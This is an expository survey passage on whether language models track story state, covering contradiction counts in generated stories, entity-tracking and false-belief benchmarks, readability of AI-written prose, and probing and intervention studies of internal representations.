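(The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it differs slightly from the rate you would calculate from the other two columns.) GPT-5 averaged about one detected contradiction per eleven stories, and all 21 systems averaged fewer than one per story. GPT-4o matched GPT-5's count per story, but its stories were about a seventh as long. MiniMax-M1 produced 30 times as many contradictions per word as GPT-5. "Often fail" fairly describes the weaker models, but hardly GPT-5.

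These counts depend on o4-mini, which misses many errors. Li and colleagues tested it on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were right. Correcting GPT-5's figure for missed errors and false reports gives 0.09 × 0.88 / 0.55, or about 0.14 contradictions per story, which is still only about one for every seven stories. Two professional web novelists found less than a fifth of the planted errors, but they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their results don't show how many a careful editor could find.

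A different judge produces very different numbers. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, took 100 prompts from the same test and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with altered instructions. Stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words under the original method, which counts each type of error at most once per story. That is nearly 50 times GPT-5's rate. A later model from the same company is unlikely to be so much less consistent, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge. When tested on planted sentences, this judge caught all 120 contradictions, but it also reported a contradiction of the relevant type in a quarter of the consistent pairs. Comparisons under a single judge can be informative, but the absolute number of contradictions in a model's stories remains very uncertain.

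If GPT-5's contradiction rate is even roughly right, it is evidence that the model keeps some record of the story. GPT-2 changed the number of a unicorn's horns after one sentence, while GPT-5 usually wrote 9,000 words without a detected contradiction. But many facts in a story, such as a name, an eye colour or a date of birth, never change, and the model can use attention to copy them from earlier text. A story can also stay consistent by rarely mentioning the same fact twice. Counting contradictions per 10,000 words doesn't account for either possibility. It would be more informative to measure how often the model is correct when it mentions a fact that has changed since the story began, such as where Mara's key is.

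### Missing, wrong or unused

Suppose a model writes that Mara moves a key from a box to a drawer, and then that Tom opens the box and finds the key. The model may have no record of the move, or it may have recorded the move wrongly, perhaps by confusing the box with the drawer. It may also have a correct record that had too little influence on the next word, because boxes in stories usually contain something. Trinley and colleagues found a case of this last kind with pronouns, in which a model became more accurate when they switched off one attention head that copied tokens.

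Chance can also produce contradictions, because software usually draws each token at random. If a story has 100 places where a contradiction is possible and the model avoids it 99.9% of the time at each, about one story in ten will contain a contradiction. That is close to GPT-5's rate, and the one bad story doesn't show that the model had no record in the other nine.

Li and colleagues found that two Qwen models' next-token probabilities were more spread out in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. Entropy, which measures this spread, was 12% higher in one model and 19% higher in the other. The researchers conclude that the models do not "err unknowingly" but choose wrongly when they are uncertain. The comparison doesn't establish this, because contradictory passages tend to contain names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. Correct mentions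 of similar facts would be a better baseline.

They also found that the distance between a fact and its contradiction averaged about 30% of the story's length for dates and times, or 2,700 words in a story of 9,000. Most current models can take in far more text than that, so the sentence that established the fact was usually still available when the model contradicted it.

Human writers make such mistakes too, and Dr Watson's wound is not the only example. In *The Dark Knight Rises*, a large group of policemen spends months trapped underground and walks out clean-shaven. The filmmakers probably didn't consider that the men would have grown beards, and no one infers from this that they had lost track of where the men had been. The rate and kind of error are more informative than any single mistake, but it is hard to compare the models' error rates with those of human authors, because fairy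 tales have been through generations of tellers and editors while the models' stories were mostly first drafts. It would be fairer to compare the models' stories with first drafts that people wrote quickly and didn't reread.

### Keeping the record outside the model

Some of these failures become visible when a model keeps written notes on its story. Wan and Chen built a system in which a model plans a story and then writes it chapter by chapter. After each chapter, the model updates notes with three parts: the current state of each character, past events that may matter later, and plot threads that the story has set up but not yet resolved. The prompt for the next chapter contains the plan and these notes but none of the earlier chapters, though the model can look those up. For comparison, the same models wrote from the same plans with only a running summary, which they rewrote after every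 chapter.

The table gives the number of contradictions the judge reported per 10,000 words. The judge checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story against everything before them.

| Model and memory | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
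| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The notes helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash at every length, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 20,000 words on. The system with notes could also reread and correct earlier chapters, so the notes don't account for all of the improvement. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 20,000 words, removing the notes raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for looking back raised it to 9.8.

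Some errors are easy to trace to the running summary a model works from. In a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Dr Vale gives her year of birth as 1961 in one chapter. The summary later has "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book she gives a full date in February 1963, which matches the summary but not the earlier chapter. In another story, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote twice that a magic stone sang. The summary changed the singing to humming and said that the stone had never sung for its owner, and a later chapter described it as singing for the first time since a much earlier scene.

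Structured notes can also contain errors. In a horror story, GPT-5.6 Luna introduced Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and called the same man Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The new name went into the notes, and the name Armitage never appeared again. A new note is checked against the earlier text only if the model searches that text, and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about the models' internal records. A model that works from a summary can't use a fact that the summary has lost, so its mistake may show only that the summary was poor. The 10,000-word stories that models wrote in one go are more relevant, because the model had the whole text in view. In those stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 9.3 reported contradictions per 10,000 words and GPT-5.6 Luna had 8.0, both worse than with notes. But GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well with a plan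 and a summary as with notes, so the improvement may have come from planning the story and writing it in chapters.

The notes show that models can often extract the state of a story and put it into words. An entry that gives a character's location, possessions and knowledge covers much of what psychologists include in a situation model. When the entry is correct and the model uses it to write the next chapter, the system as a whole has a semantic representation in the weak sense, partly written in ordinary English. The model's activations might already contain the same information before it writes the entry, or the model might work it out only when prompted.

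### Capable models that are harder to read

All these studies test whether good prose can hide poor understanding. But by October 2026, many readers were complaining that text from the newest models had become hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that slow readers down. These include long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), clauses that drop the word "that", and inanimate subjects paired with verbs for living things, as when a conversation eats its own tail.

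They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, along with some text from five small ones. All nine used inanimate subjects of this kind and rare word sequences more often than human writers did, and most also placed words that belong together farther apart. The comparison with human writing is rough because it sets chatbot conversations beside film subtitles.

In a second comparison, the researchers used a translation program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which mostly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could have expressed much the same content more simply. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed text from the small Llama models much less. Among three versions of Olmo, the effect was smallest in the base model, larger in the instruction-tuned model,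 and largest in the one trained to reason.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics, code and reasoning is responsible, because it rewards right answers and short text whether or not a person can follow them. To test this, they trained a model with a penalty for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent wordings, even for kinds of wording that were not in that training. This shows that a length penalty can change a model's style, but not that one did so in the commercial models.

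Evidence from text features is indirect, because a feature that slows readers in one experiment may cause no trouble in a familiar context. If the finding holds up, some models have become better at difficult tasks while their prose has become less suited to its readers. Inferring poor understanding from awkward text would then be as risky as inferring good understanding from smooth text. The trend can also reverse, as it did when Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to reading difficulty.

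## Do models keep track of people and objects through a story?

Entity tracking means keeping a correct record of people and objects as they change through a story. Unlike a character's name, which usually stays the same and is stated somewhere in the text, the key's location may change several times. The text may also never state related facts, such as that the box in Mara's story is now empty. Entity tracking tests for a situation model more directly than general questions do, because repeating one relevant sentence from the text may give an outdated answer.

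*Grid-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models predict changes in small artificial worlds, lists earlier tests of this kind, including the bAbI tasks. ProPara (2018) covers where things are and whether they still exist at each stage of a process. OpenPI (2020) extends this to changes in any property.

### Seven boxes

The best-known test of entity tracking in language models comes from Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A text describes what is in seven numbered boxes and then lists up to 12 changes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Here is a smaller item of the same kind, with three boxes:

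| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | coin | lamp | drum, rope |
| Put the bell into Box 1. | coin | lamp, bell | drum, rope |
| Remove the rope from Box 2. | coin | lamp, bell | drum |
| Move the coin from Box 0 to Box 1. | nothing | lamp, bell, coin | drum |

To answer correctly for Box 1, a model has to combine information from three sentences. It also has to infer that Box 0 is empty, since this is never stated. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

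Kim and Schuster designed the items to block shortcuts. They filled the boxes with random objects, because a model may have learned from other texts that eggs tend to end up in bowls. They left out any instruction to empty a box, because a model could then give the box's contents without using the earlier text. They had found this flaw, among others, in an earlier study of models' internal states. As a baseline, they picked up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box, which is harder to beat than picking from all the objects in the text.

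GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller instruction-tuned model, mostly repeated the opening description. A GPT-3.5 model did better than the random procedure, and still listed a box's contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to it. It did only slightly worse when the solved examples in its prompt used different objects and phrases from the test. It had more trouble when an instruction moved a box's contents without naming them, and its accuracy fell towards that of the random procedure as the number of changes grew.

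OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on a large amount of computer code as well as text. A GPT-3.5 model without training on human feedback could also track objects, while GPT-3 models with extra training on human demonstrations could not, so the code seemed more likely than the human training to explain this ability. Predicting the next line of a program often requires the current values of its variables, which change much as the contents of the boxes do. But OpenAI had published little about these models, and they may have differed in other ways.

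In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) therefore used models whose training is better documented, comparing each base model with a version trained further on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B (13 and 70 billion parameters) and DeepSeek 7B did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed, but those of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B improved little. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. An ordinary Llama 7B got 98% of the unchanged boxes right but only 4% of the changed ones, a failure that an overall average would have hidden.

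The pairs don't fully isolate the effect of code, because the code versions also had more training in total, and no base model received the same amount of extra ordinary text. Kim and Schuster had also shown that T5, a small model trained mainly on text, could learn the boxes task almost perfectly from examples. A model trained only on text may therefore be able to learn tracking but not do it unprompted.

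Later models track changes much better than older ones. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states in three tasks, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Older models started well but often failed after a certain number of steps.

### Objects that disappear from every box

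Models can take a shortcut even on this carefully designed test. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) experimented on the internal workings of several models and found that they treat "Remove the rope from Box 2" roughly as "stop mentioning the rope". The original test can't detect this because each object appears in only one box and a removed object never comes back. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three situations in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

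| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The item about the hat is a little unfair, because a person told to take a hat out of the wrong box may assume the writer got the number wrong and remove the hat anyway. Items like the one about the pills don't have this problem, and the larger model still failed more than a quarter of them. A model could therefore score highly on the original boxes task without keeping track of which box an object came from.

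### Tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) object that the boxes task resembles a logic puzzle more than a story, and that nobody had compared models with people on such tests. They wrote a program that fills templates with names, objects and places to make short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Anna puts a postcard in the box and notices a scarf in the basket. She moves the scarf to the drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the objects ends up.

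The stories have five levels of complexity. At level 1 there is one object in one place, at level 2 it moves once, and by level 5 there are four objects and four places. The researchers recruited 48 people online and gave them stories from the first four levels. On open questions, participants' accuracy fell from 87.2% at level 1 to 65.0% at level 4. When they had to choose between two answers, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. More complex stories are also longer, so the researchers varied whether the question was about an object from early or late in the story. The object's position made no reliable difference to accuracy, and the effect of complexity remained.

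Larger models did better. The Pythia base models all learned from the same text, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. On a measure based on probabilities, their accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron judge that they reached human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) were close to perfect at every level.

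Some of the stories contained made-up words, such as "gallel" in place of "wallet". Others contained things that don't belong in a bag or a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. If a model guessed that a key was in a drawer because keys often are, it should do worse on these stories. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the ordinary stories, although the models assigned the stories with made-up words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on where such things are usually found.

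### Comparing probabilities and answering in words

GPT-3 failed the boxes task even though it had more than 400 times as many parameters as the Pythia model that reached human level. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the questions. If a model is right about each object's location 90% of the time, it answers 90% of questions about a single object correctly. But if six objects might be in a box, it lists the contents correctly only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), because it has to be right about all six.

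Drożdż and Heilbron also used a measure that doesn't require the model to answer at all. They took a story in which Emma moves a wallet from the bag to the box, and added two possible continuations. In one, she later picks up the wallet from the box, and in the other she picks it up from the bag. The model counts as correct if

log P(right continuation | story) − log P(wrong continuation | story) > 0

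Suppose a model gives the right continuation a probability of one in a million and the wrong one a probability of one in two million. It would be correct on this measure, although it would almost never write either sentence. On the other measure, the model had to answer a question with a single word for the place. To do so, it had to treat the text as a question, follow the instructions and reply with the right word.

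Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare testing language models with testing children. A young child who knows the answer may still fail because the question is confusing. In tests of reasoning, grammar and word prediction, they found that models did worse when the test method made more demands beyond the ability being tested, and that the difference was largest for small models and those with less training.

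This helps to explain why instruction tuning, in the study by Drożdż and Heilbron, raised scores on the spoken-style questions by up to 52 points but brought no gain on the probability measure. Tuning teaches a model how to respond to a question, and the base models could apparently already use the facts about the objects to predict text. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with a billion parameters, fell from 88.5% to 78.0% on the probability measure after tuning, perhaps because tuning had made it less like a model of ordinary prose. The tuned model scored 55.3% when it had to answer in words.

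The two measures can also rank models differently. The base version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters did worse on probabilities than the one with 13 billion. After instruction tuning, the larger model scored 93.5% when answering in words, and the smaller one scored 65.6%. The researchers suspect that the larger model's low score on probabilities came from differences in how the developers trained it.

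Comparing probabilities also has weaknesses. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes an entity-tracking task on which untrained models scored about 42%, far above the supposed chance level. They did best on the items with the most changes, which ought to be the hardest. The paper traces this to differences in how long and how common the possible answers were. Those models fill in missing words and use a different scoring method, so the result doesn't directly apply to Pythia. The paired continuations in the tidying stories are also close in length, and guessing should get about half of them right. The smallest Pythia model scored 53.5% over 550 trials, which was not reliably better than guessing.

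### Would a simple rule do as well?

The controls with made-up words and improbable objects rule out guesses based on what an object is, but a model could still be using a rule that ignores what the object is. For example, it could find the last sentence that moves the object and take the last place named in it. In the story about Anna, this rule correctly gives the drawer for the scarf and the box for the watch. It also gives the right answer in all 22 sample stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print.

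An even cruder rule is to name the last place mentioned in the story, whichever object the question is about. If the other stories follow the same plan as the samples, this rule is always right at levels 1 and 2, right half of the time at level 3 and right two thirds of the time at level 4. On the mix of stories that each participant received, it would answer 14 of 18 open questions correctly, or 78%, while the participants averaged 75.3%. On the mix that the models received, which includes level 5, it would score about 55%, almost the same as the smallest OLMo 2 model when it answered in words. This may be a coincidence, and neither average shows that anyone used the rule. But because the rule scores about as well as people did, their average alone can't show that they were tracking anything. The models that scored close to 100% must have used a better method than this rule.

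Plain copying doesn't explain the models' success either. In the story about Emma, the words "the wallet from the" have already appeared once, followed by "bag". An induction head that continued the sequence would favour "from the bag", which is wrong. A model that prefers "from the box" must also use the end of the earlier sentence. At the lowest two levels, however, the wrong continuation in the samples also names more places that the story hasn't mentioned, so a model that tended to repeat places from the story would favour the right one.

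When a story states every move explicitly, you can work out where an object is from its last move. A model that did this would have a semantic representation in the weak sense, at least while it was answering. The rule can fail in other stories. If Mara moves the key "into the drawer from the box", the last place named is the box, but the key is in the drawer. If Tom then tips everything in the drawer into his bag, the key moves without being mentioned. Kim and Schuster included changes of this second kind, which were among the hardest for GPT-3.5.

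The tidying stories contain only movements, so nothing breaks, melts or changes owner. Every question is about where an object is, never about what a place contains. The correct answer is therefore always a place named in the text, and a model never has to work out that a box is now empty.

### How hurried were the people?

In a level 1 story, Dora might put a book in the basket and then check her phone. People still got the book's location wrong 13% of the time on open questions, although the story mentioned only one location. Limits in readers' situation models can hardly explain these errors. Some participants were probably inattentive or ran out of time, and similar lapses must have lowered their scores at the higher levels too.

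Participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to read the question and answer. The researchers set these limits to measure what people take in from ordinary reading. But a model can attend to every word of the story while it answers. Kim and Schuster thought a proper comparison would let people reread the text, and they themselves had no trouble with their boxes task when they could reread it. So the finding that models outperform people applies to people reading once under time pressure.

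Other parts of the design favoured the people. Drożdż and Heilbron left out anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which removed seven of the 48 from the open questions and five from the two-way choices. This doesn't remove everyone who wasn't paying attention, since a person who guessed on all 18 two-way choices would have about a 59% chance of staying in. The models also received a larger share of complex stories. These differences make it more surprising that the models did so well, but they don't make up for people being unable to reread.

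### Where does David think the wine is?

Stories also require readers to keep track of what each character knows. In a story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right continuation is "garage". In another version, David watches her move it, and the right continuation is "fridge". The story names each place twice, and the researchers varied which one came first and which came last, so a model that always named the most recent place would be right only half of the time.

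People got 82.7% of these right. The best of 41 open models, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, got 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. People and models shared one bias. Both attributed false beliefs more often when the text said a character "thinks" something than when it said where the character looks.

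In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the same stories to ask about plain facts as well as beliefs. OLMo 2 was generally better at identifying where the wine was at the start and the end than at predicting where David would look, and it learned to identify the wine's locations earlier in training. The order of the places varied, so this is better evidence of tracking than the tidying stories provide. OLMo 2 could also identify who had moved the wine, but when asked who had originally put it in the garage, it tended to name Marta. When the text ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine to the fridge.

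A reader with one connected situation model should find these mistakes strange, since David's false belief depends on who did what and who saw it. Rivière and colleagues call the model's representation "partially coherent". The model may instead have separate habits that agree on some questions and conflict on others. The largest Pythia model got nearly 90% of the tidying stories right when judged by probabilities, but Pythia models of every size did no better than chance on the belief questions, so keeping track of objects is evidently not enough for keeping track of beliefs.

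### Goals, secrets and friendships in screenplays

*STAGE* (2026) gives newer and larger models a harder test, using 151 complete film screenplays that average about 30,000 words. At successive points in a film, a model has to update a description of one character's goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints. Depending on the condition, it starts each update either from a correct description of the previous point or from its own previous description, in which case its errors can accumulate. Another model compares each description with a reference.

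| Model | Share of the current state covered, starting from a correct description | Starting from its own description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2% | 36.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely contradicted the screenplay, doing so in fewer than one in 200 of their claims about a character's current state and in 4% to 5% of their claims about what had changed. Most of their errors were omissions, which the paper calls "silent forgetting". An omission is weaker evidence than a contradiction that a model has lost track of something, because the model may have left out an old friendship only because it no longer mattered much to the story. People would also leave things out of such descriptions, and their scores would make the models' scores easier to interpret.

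The screenplay questions have definite answers. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 42 to 52 percentage points, so the models relied heavily on the screenplay and not just on what they remembered about famous films. But they often failed to work out what had changed and when. Even when a search system had found every scene a question required, 27% to 30% of their answers were wrong. They answered fewer than half of the questions about time correctly.

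## Is there a representation of the story inside the model, and is it a semantic one?

Tests of a model's answers can eliminate simple rules that might explain them, one at a time, but they can't show how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers can examine that directly because every activation is a number they can record and change. They first have to decide what would count as a representation of the story.

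Philosophers such as Jacqueline Harding set three conditions for a pattern of activity in a model to count as a representation. Suppose the pattern is meant to represent that Mara's key is in the drawer. First, it has to carry that information, so it should differ between stories where the key is in the drawer and stories where it isn't. Second, the model has to use the pattern, so changing it should change what the model writes next. Third, the pattern has to be capable of error. If it indicates "drawer" when the key is in the box, the model should write as if the key were in the drawer. A pattern that responds only to the word "drawer" can't be wrong in this way, because it doesn't represent where the key is.

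### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a token's vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

P(key in drawer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h))

If h is (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights w are (1.5, 0.5, −1), the weighted sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88. These numbers are invented, and real vectors have thousands of entries. Researchers train the weights on some stories and test them on others.

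A probe that does well on new stories shows that the model's vectors contain the information, but the model may never use it. A powerful probe might also compute the answer from the words that the vectors preserve, even if the model never did. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and often test the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

To find out whether the model uses the information, they intervene. One method erases what the probe reads, by subtracting the part of h that lies in the direction of w:

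h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

In the example, h′ is about (1.14, −1.29, 1.07). The sum is now zero, so the probe can only make a 50% guess. Another method, the interchange intervention, runs the model on two stories and copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other. If that vector carries the key's location, the model should continue the second story as if the key were where it ended up in the first.

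Tang and colleagues, who found that models treat "Remove the rope from Box 2" roughly as "stop mentioning the rope", also found that a model can encode information without using it. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could read from both the object's name and the box's number that the object had been removed, and they were rather more accurate at the number. Erasing the signal at the number did not change the model's answers, but erasing it at the object's name brought the removed object back into them. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have suggested the wrong location for the information the model uses.

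### Beakers and treasure chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for a record of the situation a text describes inside T5 and BART, two models that had learned only from text. They trained both further on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. In TextWorld, a player explores the rooms of a text-based game. If the player takes the only key from a chest, the chest is then empty, even though this is never stated.

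A linear probe then predicted the situation at the end of each text, such as the amount and colour of liquid in a beaker or whether a door was locked. The table compares the probe on T5 with three baselines. "Single" is the share of beakers, objects or pairs of objects for which every fact was right, and "whole" is the share of texts for which everything was right.

| Method | Alchemy, single | Alchemy, whole | TextWorld, single | TextWorld, whole |
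|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always guess the commonest final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, Kim and Schuster objected that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases, such as a beaker that nobody touches or one that someone drains completely. Kim and Schuster avoided this flaw in their own test with boxes.

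The Alchemy figures support the objection. Beakers ended in the same state they began in 62.7% of cases, so a probe that got all of these right would need only about a third of the others to reach 75.5%, and some of the others had simply been emptied. The TextWorld result is harder to dismiss. The best simple guess is wrong in 18.2% of individual cases, and the probe's error rate is 83% lower. But the probe recovered the whole situation only about half of the time, in games that Li and colleagues thought most people would find very simple.

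Their intervention doesn't depend on a probe. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker being drained and the other with the second. They then ran the model on the first text, but replaced its vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but T5 then wrote instructions that suited two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts. BART did so 58% of the time, compared with 20% and 16%.

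So the models used these vectors, and a wrong record could lead to wrong output. The record was wrong here because nobody in the first text had emptied the second beaker. But draining is one of the trivial cases, so the copied vectors may have carried little more than a mark meaning "drained". Li and colleagues also left open whether the models' ordinary mistakes come from errors in such records.

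T5 and BART also differ from most current models in that they encode each input token using the whole input, so the vector for "the second beaker" can reflect a sentence that comes later. In models like GPT, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the sentence in which Mara moves the key can't change the earlier vectors at "box".

### Who wasn't available?

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If the last word is "available", "he" is George. The grammar doesn't determine who "he" is, so a reader has to know how phone calls work. Such sentences are called Winograd sentences, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

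*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used 200 pairs of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The best open model tested, a version of ALBERT, which fills in missing words, preferred the right person in both sentences for only 31.5% of pairs, compared with 51% for GPT-4, 67.3% for GPT-4 when it wrote out its reasoning, and 94.1% for people.

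For pairs that ALBERT got right, the researchers swapped vectors between the two sentences, one token and one layer at a time. In the early layers, swapping the vector for "successful" or "available" reversed the model's choice. Swaps at other words, such as "tried to call", began to affect the choice at the seventh layer. From about the ninth layer, the effect of swapping the last word faded, and swaps at the two names began to affect the choice. The information had therefore spread from the last word to the rest of the sentence before the model chose a person.

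In a control where the grammar determined the answer ("They tried to call George but ... wasn't"), information went much more directly from the verb to the gap. When the two last words were synonyms, swapping had no effect. The different routes suggest that the model does more with "available" than match a verb to its subject. But they don't show that it builds a scene with two people and a phone, because a learned association between trying to call and being available might spread in the same way. Yamakoshi and colleagues also distinguish their finding from the claim that language models build the same kind of situation models as people.

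### Finding an object by its position

Later studies traced how a model gets all the way from a question to an answer. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B texts that describe the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F". No object moves, and the text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The model completed it correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

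The researchers replaced signals between attention heads with signals from an unrelated text and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This identified 72 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, those 72 alone still got 66% right. They work in steps:

1. Heads at an earlier mention of a box collect information about the statement it appears in.
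2. Heads at the box's label in the question pick this information up, and others carry it to the last token.
3. Heads at the last token use it to attend to "apple" and make that word more probable.

This route mainly carries the position of the statement in the text, rather than the name of the box or the object. Two versions of the model with extra training in arithmetic scored 82%, and the same 72 heads accounted for 72% or 73%, so the training had largely improved an existing mechanism.

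A task in which nothing moves tests a model's ability to search the text more than its ability to track changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, therefore added a swap. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After the text swaps the contents of S and R, the model must say what R contains. It might update its record of all the boxes when it reads the swap, or it might keep the original record and apply the swap only when it reads the question. If the boxes are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in order of mention, the second method turns the question about box 0 (R) into one about box 1 (S) and retrieves the sock.

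Their interventions on Gemma and Llama models favour the second method. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. The researchers then copied the attention pattern of one group of heads from a text in which the answer was in a different position. This raised the score for "rabbit" (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) by 6.79, which multiplies its odds by almost 900 against any word whose score stays the same. When the other text had different objects in the same positions, copying the pattern raised the score of that text's answer by only 0.26. These heads evidently determine which position the model attends to, and other heads retrieve what is there.

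Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven boxes and several kinds of change. They trained one set of probes to read, at the last token before the answer, which box each object was in. For objects the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes only had to read whether an object was in the box the question was about, and were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seemed to gather information about a box when the question mentioned it, rather than keep an up-to-date record of all seven.

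Linear probes could miss a record that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over many tokens. The researchers also tried to read the contents of the affected boxes from the instructions themselves, and couldn't. If they are right, these models don't update a situation model clause by clause, as readers do. Their semantic representation (in the weak sense) would be short-lived and cover only a small part of the scene. When a model writes its own story, the words "Tom opens the box and finds" would prompt it to assemble that part.

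The mark that these models attach to removed objects also gives unusually good evidence that an internal record can be wrong and lead to a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues erased the mark in cases where CodeLlama-13B had wrongly left out an object. At the layer where erasing worked best, the model then included the object in 66% of the cases in which the text had removed a hat from the wrong box, and in 73% of those with a pill in each of two boxes. The errors had arisen from the model's ordinary processing, and correcting the record often corrected the answer. Erasing the mark helped in only 24% of the cases in which the text removed a peach and then put it in another box. In those cases, the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

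### What does Carla think is in the cup?

A record of characters' beliefs needs more structure, because it has to include who believes what about which object. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories for *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* in which two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a different drink. Neither knows what the other has done unless the story includes a statement that one can see the other. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories for each test, all chosen because the model had answered questions about them correctly.

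According to the researchers, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then combines these marks in the vector at the word for the drink. That vector records, for example, that the second character filled the second container with the second drink. When asked about the second character's belief, the model first retrieves the mark "second drink" and then the word "coffee".

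In a particularly good test of this, researchers copied the vector at the last token of one story into another. In the story that received the vector, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the story the vector came from, the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was processing. If the model only moved words around, we would not expect it to answer "beer".

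When a story includes the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model links that sentence to the question and changes its answer about what Bob believes from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink. Copying the sentence's vectors from one story to another had the same effect, as long as the researchers did it before about layer 24.

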